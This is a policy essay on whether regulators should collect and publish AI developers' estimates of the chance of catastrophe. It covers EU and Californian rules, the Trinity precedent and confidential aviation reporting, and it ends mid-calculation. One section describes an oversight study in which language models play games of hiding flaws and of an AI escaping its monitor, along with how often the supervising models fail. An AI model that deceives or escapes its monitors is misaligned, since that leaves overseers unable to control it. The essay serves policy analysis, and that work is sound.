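# Should regulators ask AI developers for their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and publish them?

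## What developers say about the odds, and what the rules ask

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Several of their leaders and researchers have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and a few have estimated the probability, in one case at 25%. People in the industry informally call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they do not agree on which event counts as doom or by when it would have to happen.

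AI developers give their estimates of the chance of catastrophe in interviews, on conference stages and in social media posts. Rules in the European Union and some American states require developers to assess their gravest risks and report the results to governments, but none of the rules described below requires them to express those results as percentages and publish them. A chief executive can tell an audience that there is a one in four chance of AI going very badly, and the same company can describe a risk from its newest model to European officials as "moderate", without breaking any rule.

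People disagree about whether regulators should close this gap. Some want regulators to ask developers for their own estimates and publish the answers, while others want the answers kept confidential. A third group would not ask at all, because a poorly supported number may mislead more than it informs. Here, a developer is a company that trains the most capable models, and a self-estimate is a probability of catastrophe stated by a developer whose activity might cause it. "Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Some laws set it at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while some speakers mean human extinction.

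### The public figures

The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. On 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, asked him on stage in Washington for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not specify an event or a date. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted his answer as covering existential risks, serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems a society runs on. TechRadar's reading fits his words better, because "really, really badly" could describe outcomes much less severe than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports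 that Amodei has also given a range of 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, again without a date.

Elon Musk's figure is harder to pin down, because reports don't make clear what he is estimating. Axios wrote in September 2025 that Musk had put his p(doom) "as high as 20%", and a year later Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) used the same phrase. Neither article gives the occasion, the exact event or the period. The journalist Amanda Shendruk lists Musk at 10–30% in a table in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), where she set out to show how weak such numbers are. Musk's quoted words are vaguer. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that "most likely it'll be good". On 28 April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he warned that AI "could kill us all", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome'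 in OpenAI testimony* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more exact: in September 2026, in a post that fed a public uproar, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.)

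Other leaders describe the risk without giving a number. On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" but declined to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He added that anyone who could give an exact number must be better than he was at statistics or predicting the future. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at Oxford on 20 May 2026 that some plausible scenarios carried "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually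 pretty high".

| Speaker | When | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Reported September 2025 | Up to 20% | "p(doom)", undefined | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
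| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | "Non-zero" | AI kills everyone | None given |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | "Pretty high" | Undefined | None given |

The percentages in this table cannot be compared directly. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who gives a 25% chance of things going very badly at any time may agree completely about the risks with someone who gives a little over 10% to extinction within ten years. It is also unclear how literally speakers mean their figures. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% inside a lab can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" about an unprecedented technology, which is different from a considered judgement that the odds are nine to one against.

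Even a clear statement can be misreported. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later turns it into a chance of destruction "by 2030". A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). Spread over the four years and a few months between the post and the end of 2030, the same 10% is about 2.4% a year. Her table also lists Altman at ">0%", although he had declined to give a figure, and that entry would fit anyone who does not flatly deny the danger.

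### Kinds of estimate

Before asking developers for a self-estimate, a regulator would have to decide what it should cover, including whether it is for AI as a whole or a single model. In the post that gave more than 10% for the decade, Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the British radio station Gaydio reported. The two statements are consistent because he is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. A model-specific estimate, the probability that one named model causes a stated harm in a stated period, would exclude that future risk. So a developer could truthfully report a low risk for every model it has released while its senior staff hold a high p(doom).

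Small risks from individual releases can add up to a much larger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world's developers release fifty models over some years and that each carries an independent 0.2% chance of disaster. An official who reviews them one at a time sees a tiny risk each time, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5% (1 − 0.998^50). Someone deciding on a single release therefore needs a different estimate from someone deciding how fast the whole industry should move.

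Estimates also differ in what they assume, and some are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else happens first. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Amodei also made a conditional estimate that month, without a number. He said that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time on alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

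The link between a conditional estimate and an overall one is a short piece of arithmetic. Let S be the event that someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and let D be the disaster. If D cannot happen without S, then

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S).

An overall figure of 10% may mean a 50% chance of S and a 20% chance of disaster after it, or a 12.5% chance of S and an 80% chance of disaster after it. A government deciding whether a particular project may go ahead needs to know whether the speaker believes the 20% or the 80%, and the overall figure doesn't show which. Amodei's 25% can't be broken down this way, since he did not say what he was assuming about the pace of development or about what governments would do.

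Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thought the figure was above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said he was posting his own warning in a personal capacity and not on behalf of the company, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's 25% is the opinion of a chief executive, and nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic has adopted it. To produce a p(doom) for a company, someone would have to decide whose opinions count and how to combine them, and the figure would probably depend on that choice. Marks also wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a poll of the executives would produce a higher figure than a poll of the whole staff.

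A regulator that requires developers to give estimates doesn't have to publish them. It can keep them confidential, publish one combined figure for several developers without naming them, or publish each estimate under the company's name. Under European and Californian rules, officials already receive some risk information in full, while the public receives summaries.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

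European rules come closest to asking for a probability. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A provider can meet those duties by signing a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

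The part of the Code that deals with catastrophe is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its drafters assumed that it would bind only some five to fifteen companies. Each signatory must consider four named risks for every model the chapter covers, along with any others it identifies:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
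- large-scale cyber-attacks
- manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

For each of these, signatories gather background information, test the model, and work out how harm could come about. Then, under Measure 3.4, they "will estimate the probability and severity of harm", using methods at least as good as the state of the art.

The measure does not require a numerical probability, although that sentence, read alone, suggests it does. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples are a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", a verbal grid that pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a numerical grid with a range of percentages on one side and a range of damage in euros on the other. Two signatories may both write "unlikely" with quite different odds in mind, and the AI Office, the Commission body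 that receives the reports, could not tell this from the word alone.

The Code also gives the estimate a modest part in the decision to release a model. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets "systemic risk tiers" and uses them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, and it may add risk estimates. A signatory can therefore judge a risk by whether the model has a dangerous ability, without setting a threshold for how likely the harm is. It must also include a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment. One example the Code gives is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

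The Code comes closer to requiring a forecast in Measure 1.1. Under that measure, a signatory estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate is a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on aggregate forecasts made with other providers. It covers when an ability will arrive, and the Code has no matching requirement to estimate a date or distribution for the harm.

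Signatories put all this into a Safety and Security Model Report, which Commitment 7 describes at length. The report contains:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed (Measure 7.2)
- the risk estimates from Measure 3.4, the test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test (Measure 7.3)
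- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows (Measure 7.4)

Measure 7.3 also calls for a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers have drawn out the model's abilities as fully as they can. If a signatory gave both risks as percentages, the result would be close to a pair of conditional estimates for one named model, and much more precise than anything in the table of public statements.

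A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it may take up to 15 more business days, provided it immediately submits an interim version that includes the justification for proceeding. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. It may redact only what national security law requires it to.

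The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The Office handles the reports under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary must include "high-level descriptions" of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but a model that is as safe as one already assessed may not need a summary. So a developer that gave the AI Office a percentage could leave it out of the published summary and describe the result in words.

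### California's SB 53

California's law instead sets a threshold for the harm and lets companies choose how to assess the risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on large developers. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on, or use of, such a model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as the California Assembly's analysis of the bill words it, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the model conduct that legislators had in mind: giving expert-level help with a weapon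 of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyber-attacks without meaningful human intervention, and escaping the control of the developer or user.

The "foreseeable and material" test sets no percentage. It also concerns a far smaller event than the one Hubinger was talking about. Anyone who thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years must, to be consistent, give at least the same chance to AI killing more than 50 people in that time. However, the California definition covers only the contribution of a developer's own models. A company might believe that a disaster is likely but that a competitor will probably cause it. California would then learn little about the risk the law defines from the chief executive's high p(doom).

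Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the law's four main duties. Developers covered by the law must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, post a report on their website before they offer a new model to outsiders, send risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The law also bans false statements about these risks. In the website report, a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The summary can include a probability if the framework produces one, but an assessment written only in prose also meets the law's requirements.

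According to the bill digest carried by CalMatters, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The public reports may miss this risk, because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before customers see it. Hubinger's fear that AI will help build smarter AI faster than people expected concerns this kind of work. Because the summaries are confidential, the public cannot see the Californian document most relevant to the largest public estimates. The summaries, too, can be written entirely in words, without numbers.

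California's legislators chose this approach deliberately. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to check what the companies claim. The aim is to gather evidence for later policy. Singer and colleagues add that California still has to strengthen the system of evaluators who would do the checking. That weakness would also affect developers' own risk estimates, because a percentage in a filing is useful only to the extent that officials can ask how the developer reached it.

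### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's version is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states share one definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and website reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York therefore adds no duty to state a probability. It does give its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, more room to act, with broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those powers might one day extend to the form of risk assessments, though nothing in the amendments suggests that a percentage would be required.

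Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that SB 53 inspired frameworks in both Illinois and New York.

On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed a transparency bill. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. At the time of Gold's report, developers' binding duties to disclose catastrophic risk in the United States came from state law.

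## The case for publishing developers' estimates

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on every company building superintelligence to calculate the probability that people will lose control of it, which he calls the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). "They have to calculate the percentage." European and American rules do not require this kind of percentage.

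Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He told The Guardian that if several companies calculated the chance of catastrophe and reached a consensus, this would create the "political will" for global safety rules. That would require publication, because voters can't respond to an estimate they never see. In a debate late in 2025, carried in full by The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he described a procedure closer to drug approval, in which companies would quantify the harms and independent experts with no financial stake would weigh them against the benefits. A regulator could run that procedure without publishing the companies' numbers.

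### The figure from 1945

Tegmark named his constant after Arthur Compton, a physicist who oversaw part of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 another physicist, Edward Teller, asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the atmosphere alight. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told Compton about the concern. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski and others then did a more thorough calculation and found that heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than fusion could supply, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, went ahead on 16 July 1945.

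The famous number appeared 14 years later, in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that calculation had put the chance slightly lower. Later writers changed the figure. Horgan and The Guardian both give one in three million, nine times smaller, and the paper by Tegmark and his students gives three in 100,000, ten times larger.

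Probably nobody ever calculated the probability of ignition attributed to Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in Konopinski's analysis from which anyone could derive a probability. When Kent, a Cambridge physicist, contacted Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Kent still thinks Compton gave Buck the figure, since Compton never corrected her. If so, the figure is evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted, but weak evidence of the actual risk.

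Trinity is therefore an awkward precedent for requiring developers to give a percentage, because the physical analysis that reassured the scientists produced a safety margin instead of a probability. It better illustrates the problem with secrecy. A few people decided what risk to run with everyone's lives, and Bethe reassured a Senate committee about the atmosphere only after the United States had bombed Japan, as Time magazine reported.

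### How Tegmark's group made its estimate

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests one plan for controlling superintelligence, in which people use a weak AI system they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one. Once they trust the stronger system, they use it to supervise the next, and so on.

The researchers had language models play four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. In one game a model hides a flaw in a computer program and its opponent looks for it. In another, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while a second model plays its monitor. The others were a debate in front of a judge and the party game Mafia. From the results the researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the scoring system used in chess, for each role. They then fitted lines to show how these ratings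 change with a model's general ability, and extended the lines to a chain of supervisors. Every link in the chain has to hold, so the chance of success is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance that one supervisor succeeds. Three links that each hold 80% of the time give a chain that holds 51% of the time.

For a system 400 Elo points above the first trusted supervisor, the best achievable chance of success was 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game and 9.4% in the escape game. (In chess, a player 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9%.) The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

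According to The Guardian, Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%. That figure probably comes from the two worst games, where supervision fails about 90% of the time. The debate game would have given 48%. Engels and colleagues did not present any of these results as the Compton constant, but wrote that their method could estimate it once applied to more realistic tests. Their games were simple, they had to instruct the models to deceive, and their calculation treats each link as independent and assumes that the trends continue in stronger systems. A company that followed Tegmark's advice would face the same choices, and could roughly halve its answer by choosing a different game. Regulators would therefore need to publish the method along with any percentage.

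### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simple moral argument for disclosure in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's then-pending decision on whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He notes that the driver at least asks the passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

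His example supports an argument of this form:

- Anyone who exposes other people to a grave risk owes them the facts they need to judge it.
- The risk-taker's own estimate of the danger is one of those facts.
- AI developers expose everyone to such a risk, and their leaders have views on how large it is.
- Therefore developers owe the public their estimates.

A taxi passenger can refuse the ride, but no large engineering project could go ahead if every person on earth could veto it. Häggström accepts this limit to the comparison and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Voters need information even without individual vetoes, so the argument for disclosure still holds.

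The second premise is easier to attack, because the passenger in the story knows the risk is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for a new AI model. A supporter of publication can answer that a passenger would still want to hear the driver's guess, especially if it were 10%.

People also differ enormously in the risk they would accept. Häggström describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Kent, writing about physics experiments, calculated that to be consistent with radiation safety policy, the risk would have to be no more than about one in a million billion per year. With limits this far apart, voters can learn little from a company's assurance that its risk is "acceptable" unless they know the company's estimate.

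### Admissions against interest

People rarely say things that harm their own interests unless they believe them. A developer's high estimate of the chance of catastrophe can frighten customers and invite regulation, so it deserves more weight than a developer's reassurance.

*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports a talk that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave at an NDTV conference. Russell said that "pretty much all the leading CEOs" had admitted an enormous risk to humanity and that they say in private they wish they could stop, but that only Amodei had admitted the risk publicly. His account is second-hand, but if he is right, the public isn't hearing the statements it would have most reason to believe, and a duty to publish might bring some of them out.

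The argument gives extra reason to trust only high estimates, because a low one suits the company that gives it. Even a high estimate may partly benefit the company, since a warning can also advertise how powerful its product is. Economists have modeled when such disclosures should be believed.

### Numbers on record

Developers' estimates are hard to compare when they come only from interviews. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10% to 20% that Amodei gave at a 2023 event, and two years later he said 25% on stage. He may have become more worried, or he may have been answering a different question each time. If a regulator asked every developer the same question each year, with a fixed event and period, readers could compare the answers between companies and over time. They could also compare each answer with what the company does. These comparisons would let the public hold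 developers to account in a way that interviews don't allow.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. The institute is an advocate in this debate, and "reassuring" is a vague description. A percentage would be easier to compare with a company's conduct. A company that had put the risk at 10% would find it hard to explain lobbying against safety rules, and one that had put it at 0.01% would have to explain why its own researchers were issuing warnings.

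A dispute over a particle collider shows what outsiders can do with a published number. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State started the collider, two groups of physicists published upper limits on the chance that its collisions would create a form of matter that consumed the earth. One group at first wrote that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected, and the group removed the phrase and said it was not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable. Kent knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek fresh authorisation or to tell the press about the revision. Publication had exposed a bad judgement, but apparently too late to affect the decision. Kent wanted experts with no stake in any such experiment to help agree acceptable limits well before it began.

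### Making companies do the analysis

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reported. Supporters of mandatory estimates see this reliance on gut feeling as a reason to require them. To defend a number to a regulator, a company has to list the ways a disaster could happen, judge how likely each is and look for evidence. The requirement would therefore produce analysis that a company racing its competitors might otherwise skip, even if the resulting number were poor.

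In the debate carried by The Cognitive Revolution, Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he predicted that companies would put "a massive effort into making their things safer" if they had to demonstrate safety before release. This time he did not ask for a percentage.

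Trinity supports this argument better than it supports the constant. Teller's question led to Bethe's calculation and then to Konopinski's. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that measurements and calculations after the war had improved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". A company could do this work and keep it confidential, but publishing it adds the chance that someone like Kent will find a mistake.

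### What a disclosure could look like

In 2023 a discussion on the web forum LessWrong produced a draft. The opening post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, urged companies to explain why they were building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) if they thought it might cause extinction. It also asked them to name observations that would make them consider stopping. A commenter suggested a simpler first step, a web page on which each company states its views on the risk. The commenter's sample began by admitting that views within the company vary, and then gave the leadership's view in four invented figures:

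| Event | Whose AI | Period | Invented estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a billion people | Anyone's | None given | 10% |
| AI kills more than a billion people | The company's own | Five years | 3% |
| An AI, acting mostly by itself, takes over a large part of the world | Not stated | None given | 10% |
| AI helps terrorists kill more than a billion people | Not stated | None given | 3% |

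Even this rough sample is clearer than most executives' public statements. It specifies the size of the harm and separates the company's own AI from everyone else's. The commenter would have accepted a page of optimistic numbers, because it would at least reveal "a clear disagreement to highlight". Another participant wanted companies to publish the data and methods behind their figures too.

Three of the four figures lack a period, which matters more than it may seem. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a risk that people run again and again. If the chance of disaster is p each time and the interval between times is τ, the chance of having avoided disaster after time t is

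P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

The chance of having avoided disaster falls to one half after about 114 years if the risk is 3% every five years, but after about 23 years if it is 3% every year. A regulator using the sample would therefore need to add a time period to every line, and could also ask for the method and the stopping conditions from the original post.

### The penalty for candour

The same forum discussion included a commercial objection. Suppose OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its technology would kill more than a billion people, while Meta kept dismissing such talk as fearmongering. One participant expected OpenAI to "lose a ton of business", because corporate customers would not want to be seen buying from it. Regulators might also target OpenAI and leave Meta alone. Every company would then have a reason to keep quiet, including those whose leaders were most worried.

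Another participant doubted that the penalty was large, since Amodei had given high estimates in public without any obvious loss to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because customers may ignore a chief executive's remark in an interview but react to a formal company statement, and nobody knows how much business Anthropic would have won if he had said nothing.

The commenter who drafted the sample page suggested that companies could publish at the same time, but saw that an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. The best reason to make disclosure compulsory is that companies would then not need to make a deal with their rivals, and none could gain customers by staying silent.

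A duty to answer does not remove the whole penalty for giving a high estimate. A company that answers 10% still looks worse than a rival that answers 0.1%, whether the rival is safer, more optimistic or less honest, and a developer outside the regulator's reach need not answer at all. But if the duty did remove the whole penalty, readers would lose one reason to believe a high estimate, which is that the company gave it against its own interest.

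## The case for collecting estimates in confidence

A developer has less reason to distort its estimate if it gives the figure only to a regulator, because it does not risk losing business over a number its customers never see. This is the main argument for collecting estimates in confidence and publishing, at most, a combined forecast from several developers without naming them.

Confidentiality removes only some of developers' reasons not to be candid, because they also fear the regulator. A developer that reports a 10% chance of catastrophe may be giving officials grounds to block its next model. Any scheme therefore has to specify who can see which developer gave each estimate, and what officials may do with that information.

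### The European plan

The EU's AI Office has considered a scheme of this kind, although companies would estimate when dangerous abilities will arrive rather than how likely a disaster is. The scheme builds on Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), under which companies developing the most advanced models say when they expect to reach their next risk tier.

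Suppose a company uses three risk tiers for cyber-attacks and its best model is in the second. It might give a 20% chance of reaching the third tier by the middle of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028, and it would have to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This forecast goes into the company's Framework, the document that describes how it manages such risks. The Framework also lists the safeguards the company would need at each tier, so the AI Office can tell from the forecast roughly how long the company has to build them. Forecasting is already part of the paperwork. An example framework that METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote to fit the Code has a section on it.

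The Code lets companies draw on aggregate forecasts, but someone has to produce them. On 27 March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and collects predictions, gave a presentation on this to the taskforce in which the Code's signatories meet the AI Office. The idea was to question the companies twice a year and report anonymised results. The companies worried about how taking part would affect their compliance with the Code.

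That worry is reasonable. A company whose Framework says 2029 but whose confidential answer says 2027 has given officials evidence against its own filing. An honest company could also be in difficulty if the industry's median date turned out to be two years earlier than its own. Samwald and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the Code says that information about future developments "will be understood as subject to change". But that is not a promise not to use a forecast against the company that gave it.

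The taskforce next met on 17 July. The European Commission's notice says only that the meeting focused on the Code's safety and copyright chapters. CADE's fuller summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), lists discussions of how people use models after release and how companies should respond to unsafe competitors, but does not mention aggregate forecasts. In October the Commission published guidance on a different part of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a company should divide responsibility for risk among those who oversee it, own it, monitor it and provide independent assurance. A regulator that wanted one forecast from each company could specify which of these people should give it.

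Regulators could use the same procedure to ask for a probability of catastrophe, provided they specified the event and the period. Even forecasting specialists can confuse these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction "within the next few decades", although he had specified neither extinction nor a date. The paper compares this figure with experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe.

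### What pilots told NASA

The best evidence that confidentiality makes people more candid comes from aviation. In 1975, after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people, the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a programme for reporting hazards and mistakes, but it failed. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how most aviation organisations opposed the programme, partly because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions.

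The FAA then asked the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to act as an "honest broker". From 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers sent their reports to NASA. An analyst telephoned the sender if a report needed more detail, then removed the name and anything else that might identify the sender. NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours. Only reports of crimes or accidents left NASA with a name attached. The FAA also agreed, with some exceptions, not to punish anyone involved in an incident if someone had reported it in time. NASA received 16,000 reports in less than three years, which was more than 5,000 a year. The designers had expected 2,000 a year.

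This success doesn't show which protection mattered most, because the intermediary, the anonymity and the immunity were introduced together. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed keeping the anonymity and dropping the immunity, which would have helped to distinguish their effects. Bond complained that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, and that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. The president of the airline pilots' union replied that nobody would supply details if the FAA could then use them to build a case against them. Under the compromise they reached, the person who filed a report could still escape a penalty, but colleagues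 no longer could, and the FAA could continue its investigation and record a violation.

Denmark provides a better test of confidentiality alone. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. Airlines protested, and by 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, according to a presentation for the authority by Christensen (2007). The timing suggests that the disclosure caused the fall, though figures from one small country can't rule out other causes. In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new system, which Denmark described to other governments in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that the law made reporting compulsory, gave immunity to those who reported, and made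 it an offence to breach their confidentiality. Dekker and Laursen say that, more widely, reports rise steeply when a system becomes confidential, and fall or almost stop when courts threaten to expose the people who file them.

These precedents only partly support the case for confidential estimates. A pilot who reports a near miss describes something that happened, and an analyst can compare the account with thousands of others. A developer estimating the chance of catastrophe is making a forecast, and the regulator would have only a handful of estimates to compare. Confidentiality may remove a reason for developers to shade their estimates, but it can't make those estimates well informed. The precedents also concern individuals, whereas a company's lawyers would probably review its answer before any regulator saw it.

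A regulator could get closer to the aviation model by asking developers' staff directly. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes something similar for AI accidents, a national system in which people could reveal their identity only to those who receive the reports. This general approach has modest expert support. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 kinds of policy. The specialists rated incentives to find and disclose risks as one of the two most promising, and mandatory audits as among the least. But they were not optimistic about most of the options, and they answered in early 2025, before the European and Californian rules took effect.

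### Five invented answers

Suppose five firms tell a regulator, in confidence, that the chance of some defined catastrophe within ten years is 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 25%. The regulator wants to publish one figure. The mean is 7%. The median, the middle answer, is 2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 3.5%:

(1 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 25)^(1/5) = 500^(1/5) ≈ 3.5.

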